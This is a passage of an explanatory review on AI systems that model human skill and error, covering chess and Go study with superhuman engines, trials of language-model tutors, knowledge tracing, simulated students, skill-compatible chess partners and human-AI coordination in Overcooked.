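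No controlled trial of this kind of training appears to have been published, and Maia Chess reports no learning outcomes for its platform. Researchers could run a fairly simple trial by randomly assigning players to study for the same number of hours with either an engine alone or an engine and human-move predictions, then comparing their results in games without help. Until someone does this, the case for Maia as a teacher rests on the argument above and on evidence from other kinds of teaching.

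### Learning from AI that doesn't model people

Professional Go players offer a reason for doubt, because they improved markedly after they gained access to superhuman programs that made no attempt to model them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to find its own preferred move in each position and to estimate the chance of winning after that move, *w*(AI), and after the professional's move, *w*(human). The quality of the professional's decision was then

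$$\text{DQI} = 100\% - \left(w_{\text{AI}} - w_{\text{human}}\right)$$

which is win-probability loss turned upside down, so that a perfect move scores 100%. Average quality changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. It rose sharply once superhuman programs became available over the following year or so.

Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. After 2016, these novel moves came earlier and were better. They had been on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Other moves then improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which nearly closed the gap. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.6 points per move would add up to about 18 points of win probability against an opponent who had not improved.

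The professionals had probably learned something more general than the programs' exact moves, because quality also rose where memorised sequences would be little use. Shin and colleagues found a similar rise in quality among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Quality also rose in moves 21 to 50, when at least 99% of games are already unique, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.

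A before-and-after comparison can't establish that AI caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that makes coincidence less likely. Go players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The soldiers may also have had less time to practise. The same review cites a study in which younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

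So learners don't always need a teacher that models them, but professionals have advantages that most learners lack. They study for a living, and they can try their own idea on the program, see it fail, and work out why. Because they know what confused them and can investigate it, they in effect supply the model of the learner themselves. A beginner who sees that a move cuts the chance of winning by 12 percentage points may not know what to ask next. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that amateurs have noticeably improved too, but the measurements it cites, from Shin and colleagues, cover only professionals.

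### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched inside AlphaZero for chess ideas that people don't have, then tried to teach those ideas to grandmasters.

They represented a concept as a list of weights, **v**, on the activity of the units in one layer of the network. AlphaZero's tree search produces a preferred line of play and many inferior ones, and Schut and colleagues assumed that one or more concepts explain the preference. They therefore looked for weights that score the network's activity **z** at least as high at each step of the preferred line (+) as at the same step of an inferior one (−):

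$$\min \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^+_t \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^-_t \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

Minimising the total size of the weights sets most of them to zero, so each concept involves as few units as possible. A usable solution has to exclude setting every weight to zero, which would satisfy the inequality trivially. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

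A chess player can't make sense of a list of weights, so for each concept the researchers collected prototypes, positions where AlphaZero's preferred line satisfies the same inequalities. They turned these positions into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

Most of the candidate concepts were useless for teaching because they applied to only one position or didn't help anyone play better. Schut and colleagues filtered them by trying to teach them to a weaker network, an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on fewer than 20% of a concept's puzzles. They trained this student to imitate the finished version on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. With a good concept, the student learned as much about those puzzle positions from 50 passes through a small set of puzzles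 as from 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary self-play training.

This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest, keeping only concepts that could be reconstructed better from the network's activity in AlphaZero's games than from its activity in human games. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved a set of puzzles without help, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no explanation in words and no names for the concepts.

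| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later and come out ahead. Chess players know each idea in this plan, but they don't normally combine them in such a position.

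The study had no control group that took both sets of puzzles without the lesson in between, so part of the improvement may have come from something else. The second set may have been easier for some players, or players may have just learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues think expecting strange moves is less of a concern with world-class players, who look for unusual ideas anyway, but they describe the study as a proof of concept.

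AlphaZero has no model of people, but the teachability filter is a crude model of a learner, so this case doesn't show that a teacher can do without one. The filter uses the early checkpoint in place of the grandmaster to estimate which ideas someone who lacks them could learn from examples. The novelty filter adds a rough model of what people already know. Without these filters, the researchers would have had to choose 13 concepts from a collection in which almost none were suitable.

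The checkpoint is a poor substitute for a person, just as Leela's early checkpoints predicted human moves poorly. It also learns by going over the same puzzles dozens of times, while a grandmaster studies a few solutions in depth. Schut and colleagues did not try teaching the rejected concepts to anyone, so the experiment can't show whether the filter selected the concepts that people can learn. A model of strong human players might choose better, and could at least identify the puzzles that grandmasters are likely to get wrong.

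### Language models as tutors

Go professionals and grandmasters study AI to improve, but schoolchildren often use it to finish an exercise. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested the consequences with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. They randomly assigned classes to practise maths with textbooks and notes, an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot called GPT Base, or a version with safeguards called GPT Tutor. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher explained a topic, the pupils practised with their assigned help, and then everyone took an exam on similar problems without any help.

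| Group | Practice score compared with textbooks | Exam score compared with textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports that most pupils with GPT Base simply asked for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but copying answers is no better practice when the answers are correct.

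The pupils also misjudged their own progress. Those with GPT Base believed they had learned as much as the textbook group, and those with GPT Tutor believed they had done better. If people enjoy a tool for teaching maths or chess and feel that it works, that is therefore weak evidence that it does.

GPT Tutor did have some information about how learners err. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, GPT Tutor's prompt contained the solution to every problem and the mistakes students commonly make, and instructed it to give hints in stages and never the whole answer. The trial tested these changes together, so the effect of the list of mistakes alone is unknown. The combined changes prevented harm, but pupils who had practised with GPT Tutor did no better in the exam than those who had used a textbook.

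Later trials have been more encouraging. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes one that Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi ran with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Some pupils chatted with human tutors, and others received messages that a language model had drafted and a human tutor had checked. On new problems from later topics, pupils who received the AI-drafted messages succeeded 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those who chatted with human tutors. The trial was small, and because tutors checked the messages, it tested AI working with tutors more than AI working alone.

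*StudentBench* (2026), a much larger study, compared AI tutoring, expert human tutoring and no tutoring among 2,383 people practising for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. AI and human tutoring produced statistically equivalent gains. The best AI tutor beat the human average in five of the seven subject areas, though choosing the best of several tutors after seeing the results favours the AI. One AI tutor matched the gains from human tutoring at about 1/900 of the cost.

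These trials compare whole tutors, so they can't isolate the value of modelling the student. In *StudentBench*'s quantitative sessions, faster replies went with more messages, more correct practice and larger gains, which suggests that something as simple as reply speed may matter too. Tutors also don't seem to need a stronger model. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many experiments, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used the more capable ChatGPT-4.

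### Keeping track of what a student knows

Educational software modelled students long before language models existed. The best-known method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1994. For each skill, the program keeps a probability *L* that the student has learned it. It also needs the chance that a student who has the skill will slip and answer wrongly (*s*), the chance that one who lacks it will guess right (*g*), and the chance of learning it from one exercise (*r*). After a correct answer, Bayes' rule gives

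$$L' = \frac{L(1-s)}{L(1-s) + (1-L)g}$$

and after a wrong one

$$L' = \frac{Ls}{Ls + (1-L)(1-g)}$$

The program then allows for what the student may have learned from the exercise itself:

$$L_{\text{next}} = L' + (1-L')\,r$$

Suppose a program estimates a 40% chance that a student can add fractions, with *s* = 0.1, *g* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.15. If the student answers correctly, the first formula gives 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12), or 75%, and the allowance for learning raises this to about 79%. A wrong answer would lower the estimate to about 22%. The program keeps setting exercises on the skill until the estimate passes a threshold, often 95%, and then moves on.

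Knowledge tracing needs very little data and follows an individual over time, which the Maia networks for a given rating don't do. But it treats all wrong answers alike. A student who adds the numerators and the denominators, turning ½ + ⅓ into ⅖, gets the same update as one who makes an arithmetic slip, although the two students need different help.

It also works badly when nearly everyone fails at first. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, where beginners learning to program usually fail their first attempts because of small syntax errors. If every first attempt counts as a wrong answer, the estimate in the fractions example falls to about 17% and stays there, however much the student learns.

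Chung and colleagues replaced the single yes-or-no skill with three quantities: how well a student starts on a topic, how well they could eventually do, and how fast they improve. A language model reads the student's code and conversations to judge how many serious attempts a problem took and whether the student was trying to understand or just asking for the answer. The system keeps a range of plausible values for the three quantities and narrows it as evidence comes in. To choose the next problem, it simulates how a student with those values would respond to many possible sequences of easier and harder problems. It sets the first problem from the best sequence, then repeats the process.

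An experiment in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei tested this. Every student had the same lessons and the same chatbot. Half received problems in an order the system chose for them, and half in a fixed order from easy to hard. In a written exam without devices, the students whose problems the system ordered scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The course enrolled 1,047 students, and the analysis covers the 770 who met its criteria. Drop-out rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

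This is the most direct evidence that modelling a learner improves teaching, because only the order of the problems differed. Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Students with a personal sequence completed about as many problems as those without one, but spent longer on them and had more productive conversations with the chatbot. Chung's explanation, in an interview with The Hechinger Report, is that students "usually don't know what they don't know", so a tutor that waits for questions can't help them enough.

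An effect of 0.15 is small compared with some others. *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026), a paper about a university tutoring system, cites a pooled estimate of 0.67 standard deviations for ChatGPT across 35 experiments. But those experiments mostly test whether having a chatbot helps at all, whereas both of Chung's groups had one. Chatbot studies also tend to be short. In another set of experiments that Chung and colleagues examined, about 70% lasted eight weeks or less, and the typical group had around 36 students.

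The trial compared the model with a fixed order of problems, so a much simpler rule, such as setting a harder problem after each success, might have achieved the same result. The model also estimates only how much a student knows, so the trial supports fitting the difficulty to the learner but doesn't test the more ambitious idea behind Maia, that a teacher should predict the particular mistake a learner will make.

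### Can a language model play the student?

Chung's system represents each simulated student as three numbers. Simulated students that could talk, misunderstand and make believable mistakes would be far more useful. Developers could test a tutor on thousands of them before any child used it, and trainee teachers could practise on them.

Language models are an obvious choice for this role, but they tend to be too competent. Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai (2023) had models simulate many different people answering obscure factual questions, such as the melting point of aluminium. Real people's guesses vary widely, but with some of the more advanced models, almost every simulated person gave the exact answer. The researchers called this hyper-accuracy distortion. Centaur's recall of 256 digits is a similar failure.

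Describing a student's misconception to a language model doesn't necessarily help it predict the student's mistakes. In *Novice Learner and Expert Tutor* (2023), Naiming Liu, Shashank Sonkar and colleagues gave models a maths question and a description of a misconception, and asked which wrong answer the student would choose. The models could easily solve the questions but struggled to predict the answer the misconception would lead to. A prompt that asks for "a weak 12-year-old" gives them even less information, so they may make mistakes unlike those of real students, much as a weakened chess engine plays unlike a weak human.

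Another remedy is to train the model on mistakes. Sonkar and colleagues did this for algebra in *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions* (2024). The models learned to reproduce a given misconception but became worse at problems where it didn't apply. For example, a student who mishandles negative signs can still solve an equation that has none, but the simulated student often couldn't. Mixing correct solutions into the training data fixed this, in some cases with only one correct solution for every four faulty ones. However, a program had generated the faulty solutions from rules, so the experiment shows that a model can acquire the errors it is trained on, which is easier than predicting those of a real student.

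The Maia models avoid this problem by learning from mistakes that people made. Few school subjects have a comparable record of each step of a student's work, along with a reliable measure of the student's level. *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* reports that Mannekote and colleagues identified the divergence between simulated and real learners as a fundamental problem for validation, and called for controlled studies in classrooms. The divergence is especially misleading because simulated students tend to learn more easily than real ones. If a simulated student understands fractions after one hint, a tutor that gives one hint and moves on will seem to work very well, and its developers won't discover the problem until the tutor is used with a real student who needs four hints.

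## Can a strong AI play so that a weaker partner can carry on?

Teaching is judged by how the student later plays alone, but when a strong AI and a weaker player share a game, the weaker player has to cope with the AI's moves immediately. This can be hard, as when the club player is left with a knight sacrifice and no follow-up. Applied to 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, Barthelemy's formula suggests that a modelled beginner would typically have about a 1% chance of finding the best move eight half-moves in a row.

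Records of real play also show that the engine's top-ranked move isn't always the best one for a person. *From Engine-Optimal To Human-Optimal* (Elbert, Landeck and Flath, 2026) used millions of decisions from online chess to find positions in which people did better with a different move. Players who know a position well may choose different moves from players who don't, so the moves may not explain all of the difference in results.

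Hamade and colleagues tried to build strong agents that take a weaker partner into account. They call an agent skill-compatible if it performs well when a weaker partner shares the task. Their ideal is handoff robustness, which means that a much weaker player should be able to take over from the agent at any point and still do well.

### Two team games

They tested this in two chess games in which each team has a senior and a junior. The junior was usually Maia 1100, a network that predicts the moves of 1100-rated players, who are at about the 20th percentile on Lichess. The opposing senior was a small but superhuman version of Leela.

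In the coin-flip game, a coin flip before every move decides whether the senior or the junior plays it, and the two can't consult. The senior has to leave positions its junior can handle, but it can't simply play safe, because the other team's Leela will exploit weak moves. Hamade and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that may have to hand control to the driver at any moment.

The other game is hand and brain, a variant popular with amateurs and grandmasters. The senior is the brain and names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the junior is the hand and chooses a move with a piece of that type. The junior draws the move at random from its probabilities, so the senior can't be certain what it will do. The paper compares this to software that screens stocks and leaves the final choice to a person. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain for a weaker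 hand, he often picks moves he considers inferior because they suit his partner.

### Three ways to build a senior

The tree agent is Maia 1100 with a tree search added. Search made Maia worse at predicting human moves, but the tree agent isn't meant to predict them. Maia supplies both the candidate moves and the evaluations, so the search needs no superhuman engine and finds moves that work out well if everyone keeps playing like an 1100-rated player.

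The look-ahead agent, which the paper calls the expector, calculates what will happen over the next two half-moves. In the coin-flip game it chooses the move

$$m^* = \arg\max_m \; \mathbb{E}_{s \in \{00,\,01,\,10,\,11\}}\big[\,w \mid (m,s)\,\big]$$

where *w* is the chance of winning according to a strong engine. Each *s* stands for one possible result of the next two coin flips. The first flip decides which opponent replies and the second decides which teammate moves after that. All four results are equally likely, so the expectation is a plain average over four cases. To simulate them, the agent needs models of the other three players.

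Suppose the agent is considering three moves, with these invented chances of winning:

| Move | Senior replies, senior continues | Senior replies, junior continues | Junior replies, senior continues | Junior replies, junior continues | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | 62% | 30% | 75% | 45% | 53% |
| Quiet move | 58% | 54% | 64% | 60% | 59% |
| Trap | 54% | 50% | 80% | 76% | 65% |

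Leela would choose the sacrifice because it assumes strong play from both sides, so it in effect uses only the first column. The look-ahead agent predicts that its junior would probably waste the sacrifice, so it chooses the trap, which a weak opponent would fall into and a strong one would avoid with little loss.

In hand and brain, the agent applies the same principle to the junior's choice among the moves of each type of piece:

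$$p^* = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim D_p}\big[\,w \mid m\,\big]$$

Here *D*ₚ is the set of probabilities with which the junior would choose each move after hearing "knight" or "rook". If the best knight move wins 70% of the time, the other knight moves win 40%, and the junior finds the best one only 20% of the time, then naming the knight wins 46% of the time. Naming the rook is better if every rook move wins 50%.

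Hamade and colleagues made the third senior, the self-play agent ("attuned" in the paper), by having teams of Leela and Maia play the two games against each other and training Leela further on the results. The agent learns which positions turn out well when a junior is on the team, without being given an explicit forecast of what the junior will do. They consider it the most practical of the three because it is the easiest to modify and generalise, although it is the only one that needs training.

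### Weaker players, stronger teams

Hamade and colleagues played between 1,000 and 10,000 games for each pairing and counted a draw as half a point. All juniors in these games were Maia 1100.

| Senior | Coin-flip game, against a Leela-led team | Hand and brain, against a Leela-led team | Ordinary chess, against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Look-ahead agent | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
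| Self-play agent | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (coin-flip version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

All three agents beat Leela when leading a team but lost heavily to it when playing alone. The look-ahead agent scored 14% against Leela in ordinary chess, which is equivalent to being about 315 points weaker by the Elo formula. Its team scored 66.5% against Leela's team, equivalent to being about 120 points stronger.

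The last column shows that the agents' advantage over Leela doesn't come simply from being stronger. Leela being too strong for its partner doesn't explain it either, because then any senior closer to the junior's level would do better. A second Maia is as close to the junior as a senior can be, and it did terribly (bottom row).

In hand and brain, adapting to the junior added about as much to the score as having a superhuman senior in the first place. Maia 1100 playing alone, with nobody naming the piece, took 40% of the points against the Leela-led team. With Leela as its brain, it would take 50%, because the two teams would be identical. With the tree agent as its brain, it took 60%. With a second Maia as its brain, it took only 27.5%, because restricting the hand to one type of piece does harm unless the brain has information the hand lacks.

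### Helping and tricking

Both teams had the same junior, so any difference in how the two juniors played must come from the seniors. In the coin-flip games between the look-ahead agent and Leela, the agent's own moves lost an average of 1.37 points of win probability, and Leela's lost 1.16. But the agent's junior lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's junior lost 4.21. The agent therefore lost 0.21 points more than Leela on each of its own moves, but its junior lost 0.84 less. For the tree agent, these differences were 0.76 and 0.89, a much smaller net gain. The juniors' results differed most in winning positions, where a weak player has the most win probability to lose.

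A senior can create this difference in several ways. It can trick the opposing junior into a worse move on the very next turn. It can help its own junior to a better move on the turn after that. It can also have an indirect effect, which appears only later, for example by steering the game towards positions that suit its junior. Hamade and colleagues estimated each effect after adjusting for the different positions that the two teams faced. The figures are in points of win probability, with Leela's effect in the same games in brackets:

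| Effect | Tree agent | Look-ahead agent | Self-play agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking the opposing junior | 0.54 (−0.03) | 1.38 (−0.27) | 0.25 (−0.01) |
| Helping its own junior, after the opposing junior replies | 0.36 (0.26) | 0.61 (0.30) | 0.21 (0.34) |
| Helping its own junior, after the opposing senior replies | 0.46 (0.15) | 1.88 (0.12) | 0.25 (0.20) |
| Indirect advantage over Leela | 0.56 | −0.18 | 0.37 |

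The look-ahead agent wins through large immediate effects and has no useful indirect effect, as expected of a program that plans only two half-moves ahead. This could be a weakness in a real handoff, because preparing a partner for the next move may not be enough if the partner has to carry on for much longer. In the coin-flip game, the senior is usually back within a move or two and can repair any damage, but a driver who takes over from a car may have to drive the rest of the way.

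The self-play agent showed no helping effect. Its gains came from tricks and from indirect effects, which may include making the game harder for the other team.

These results complicate the paper's claim to have measured legibility. A team's score only partly reflects how well the junior can follow up its senior's moves, because a senior can also win by confusing the other side. A task such as diagnosing a patient has no opponent to confuse, so the look-ahead agent's 66.5% probably overstates what the method might offer there.

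Tricks also matter in hand and brain. Hamade and colleagues compared each move the hand played with the move it would have chosen freely. Only the look-ahead agent's instructions improved the hand's moves, by 0.3 points on average. The tree agent had the best results in this game, but its instructions made the hand's moves 0.2 points worse.

Naming a piece is risky for any brain. When the hand wanted to move a different piece, the instruction saves 4 to 6 points if the hand then finds the move the brain had in mind, but loses 1 or 2 points if it plays another move with the named piece. The tree agent made up for its losses elsewhere. Its hand faced easier decisions, since it would have lost 3.29 points per move if left to choose freely, compared with 3.75 for Leela's hand. Opponents also lost more on their next move after the tree agent corrected its hand (4.8 points) than after Leela did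 (3.8).

### The same knowledge can help or exploit

The look-ahead formula applies the same model of human error to partners and opponents. Whether the model benefits a weak player depends on which side they are on, because the agent avoids positions where its own junior would go wrong and seeks positions where the opposing junior would. In the invented example, the agent chose the trap. If the opposing junior could never reply, only the first two columns would count, and the quiet move would average 56%, the trap 52% and the sacrifice 46%. The same agent, with the same model of human error, would then play the quiet move, which helps its partner.

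AI that exploits weaker players has been tested with people on a much larger scale than AI that helps them. Most of these tests come from odds chess, in which the stronger side starts with fewer pieces. An ordinary engine is poorly suited to this because it picks moves that hold up against the best replies, and against those a side without its queen is lost whatever it plays. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how developers adapted Leela by training it on games against an engine that emulates strong human play. In an unofficial match at 15 minutes a game plus ten seconds a move, the new network played the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman without one of its knights, winning 14 games, drawing two and losing two.

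The search also had to change, because a longer search normally finds better replies for the opponent as well as better moves for Leela. *Search-contempt* (2025) freezes the opponent's expected choices after a set number of simulations, so further search improves Leela's moves while the expected replies stay imperfect. In a test where Leela played without its queen and simulated 800 continuations per move, this method won 57.8% of games, compared with 35.3% for ordinary search. Against people online, it added about 150 Elo points.

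In 2026, Leela's developers offered a $300 prize to the first titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. That advantage would normally decide a game between club players. Grandmasters, international masters and one other player of similar strength played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second a move. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), only Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2700, finished ahead, with 20 points to 14. Leela often played for blocked positions where its opponent couldn't see how to make progress without giving material back, and beating it took more than 70 moves on average.

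The short time limits contributed a lot to these results. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who ran the challenge, expects Leela's score to drop noticeably with each extra minute on the clock. Leela is also far stronger than its opponents at ordinary chess, so not all of its success comes from anticipating errors. The comparison between the two search methods is better evidence that anticipating errors helps, since it changes only what Leela expects the opponent to do.

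### When the partner is someone else

The look-ahead agent had an unusual advantage in the main experiment, because it predicted the junior's moves using Maia, which was also the junior. It couldn't predict which move Maia would sample, but it had the exact probability of each. No system will have such an exact model of a person, so it matters how well a senior plays with a partner it wasn't designed for.

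Hamade and colleagues first varied the junior's level by building a second set of seniors for Maia 1900 and swapping partners between the sets. The seniors built for Maia 1900 always worked with Maia 1100, but those built for Maia 1100 sometimes failed with Maia 1900. The researchers' explanation is that a senior that expects weak players takes bigger risks to exploit them. A stronger opposing junior doesn't fall for the trap, and the senior is left with a bad move. A senior that expects stronger players misses some opportunities against weak ones but isn't punished for its caution. If so, a system that is unsure of someone's level should probably overestimate it when setting traps. The same doesn't necessarily apply to helping, since ordinary engines are poor teammates because they overestimate their partners.

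In a harder test, the juniors were 23 versions of Maia, each fine-tuned on the games of one Lichess player rated between 1400 and 1900. The senior was a look-ahead agent with access only to the general Maia network closest to the player's rating. In 3,000 coin-flip games per player, the senior clearly beat the Leela-led team when paired with 18 of the 23 juniors, and the results for the other five were too close to call. The median score was 53.3%.

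This is a good sign for practical use, because a rating is much easier to get than thousands of someone's games. But 53.3% corresponds to an advantage of only about 23 Elo points, compared with about 120 in the main experiment. The less exact model may not account for all of the drop, because these juniors were also several hundred points stronger than Maia 1100, so there were fewer mistakes to prevent or provoke. In a smaller test with two players, seniors built for the individual beat Leela by more than the general ones did.

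To test a junior with a different style, Hamade and colleagues limited Stockfish's search depth until it played as well as Maia 1100. The look-ahead method could still produce a senior that beat Leela with this partner, but self-play training couldn't. Seniors built for either junior lost when paired with the other.

The two juniors were equally strong but made different errors, so a senior can't predict from a rating alone what its partner will find difficult. Developers who test a cooperative AI with a weakened engine instead of a person may therefore build a system that works well in the laboratory but fails with people of the same strength.

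### People as partners

Every junior in these experiments was a program, and Hamade and colleagues name tests with human players as the natural next step. No published study appears to have paired one of their seniors with a person. The Maia Chess website lets the public play hand and brain with Maia, but not as part of an experiment. Two later studies address parts of the question.

In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 members of a chess club, rated from 400 to 2200, played hand and brain with a Maia model set to 1500. Each player chose on every turn whether to be the hand or the brain, and played against a bot close to their own rating. The teams won 13 games, drew four and lost four. Nobody played the same bot alone or with a different partner, so the results can't show whether Maia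 helped.

The interviews are more informative. Several players became wary of Maia after one or two bad moves and began choosing the brain role to restrict what it could do. One deliberately named pieces that Maia couldn't easily lose. These players were acting as skill-compatible seniors without any training, much as Nakamura describes. Others took the hand role when a position offered too many options, and let Maia narrow the choice.

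The players didn't trust Maia much, rating it on average 3.0 for trust and 2.4 for team cohesion on a scale from 0 to 6. They knew only that their partner was an AI, and it communicated nothing except the name of a piece. One player wondered, "why does it want me to move that piece?" Two suspected Maia of playing badly on purpose. A partner that makes human mistakes can still be hard to understand, and a skill-compatible senior might seem even stranger, since it sometimes passes over a better move for reasons its partner can't see.

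The other study kept the division of labour in hand and brain but did without a model of human error. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, recruited 1,600 people to play a game about fighting a forest fire. On each turn, an AI scored every burning tile on a scale from 0 to 1 according to how useful it would be to put out. The person could choose only among tiles whose scores were close enough to the best:

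$$q(a) \ge q(a_{\text{best}}) - \varepsilon$$

The system also added a little random noise to the scores. At ε = 0 the AI in effect makes the decision, and at ε = 1 the person chooses freely. The researchers tried many values with different groups of games and found that about 0.1 worked best. At that setting, people did about 30% better than people without help, measured by how much of the forest caught fire. They also did 2.3% better than the AI alone, which is complementarity, but by a small margin and in a simple game.

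The system succeeded without predicting anyone's mistakes because it removes the worst options. In the fire game, the player can choose only actions that the AI rates nearly as highly as its own choice, whereas in hand and brain, a junior told to move a knight can still choose a terrible knight move. The AI also narrows the options again on the next turn, so the player never has to find a difficult follow-up unaided. But if the AI dropped out halfway, the player would face the remaining fire with every bad option available again.

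## Do AI partners trained on human behaviour work better with people?

Since 2019, researchers have paired several hundred people with AI partners in a simulated kitchen. Some of these partners had learned from human play and others had not. Hamade and colleagues tested their chess seniors only with artificial juniors. The kitchen also differs from hand and brain and the fire game, where the rules fix what the AI contributes to each decision, so the partners can't get in each other's way. In the small kitchen, two cooks act at the same time without such rules, and each has to guess what the other is about to do.

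### Why practice with copies fails

AlphaZero became superhuman by playing only itself. This is safe in a two-player contest because an opponent's unexpected mistake helps the agent. When the two players are partners, an unexpected mistake can hurt both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small games. In the competitive one, the agent assumes that its opponent will reply perfectly and picks a move that guarantees 3 points. The opponent makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative one, the agent picks a move that earns 8 points if its partner also chooses well. The partner makes a mistake, and the two get 1 point, the worst possible result.

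Agents trained through self-play can also fail with a partner who makes no mistakes. In the card game Hanabi, players see one another's cards but not their own, and can give only short hints. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned together to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play. This convention works perfectly between copies of the agents, but no person would understand it.

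*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that a cooperative game may have many workable conventions, of which people use only a few. Nothing in self-play steers agents towards those few, even with unlimited computing power, so agents that invented a language from scratch would almost certainly not invent English.

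### A human model in the kitchen

Carroll and colleagues built their test from the video game Overcooked. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, as many times as they can before time runs out. The test uses five kitchens that pose different problems. One is a ring-shaped corridor, where the players block each other unless they go around in the same direction.

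The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and divided them into two sets. From each set they trained a network to imitate the players. One network served as a practice partner, and the other stood in for a person in early tests. The imitations were crude and sometimes walked into another player repeatedly, so the researchers added a rule that made them act at random when stuck.

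The agent learned by trial and error, rather than by imitation, which actions led to the most soup when its partner was the imitation network. In most kitchens it had to start with self-play and switch gradually to the imitation network, because otherwise it tended to let a competent partner do all the cooking.

Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. Teams with the agent trained on the human model scored higher than teams with self-play agents in three kitchens, and about as high as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall lead over both plain self-play agents and agents trained in a population of three was statistically significant. In some cases, a person and this agent did better together than two people did. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the agent did less well in two kitchens because the human model was poor there.

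The strength of the result depends on which games are counted. Some participants deliberately obstructed the agent to see what would happen, and the researchers inspected the games and removed 41 that were uncooperative or broken. With those games included, the lead over plain self-play just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

The agents' behaviour fits the explanation about conventions. In a kitchen with two pots, self-play agents used only one, and waited for the person to collect soup from it while the person filled the other. The agent trained on the human model used both pots. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged another explanation, though they thought it unlikely. Their human model was erratic, and any erratic partner might have taught the agent to cope with surprises, whether or not it resembled a person.

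### Varied partners instead of human ones

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, provided evidence for this explanation. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting parameters, which was enough for them to develop different conventions. They kept three versions of each agent, from the start, middle and end of training, to represent different levels of skill. They then trained a new agent to score well with all 96 of these partners. Because the partners' behaviour no longer changed, the new agent had to adapt to them.

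In a study with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games, this agent scored significantly higher than one trained with a human model. People also preferred it, though that result was barely significant (p = 0.047). Strouse and colleagues confirmed that training with a human model works better than plain self-play. They also found that human data can make a partner more pleasant without raising the score. People clearly preferred the agent trained with a human model to agents from a population that had trained together, though both kinds delivered about the same amount of soup.

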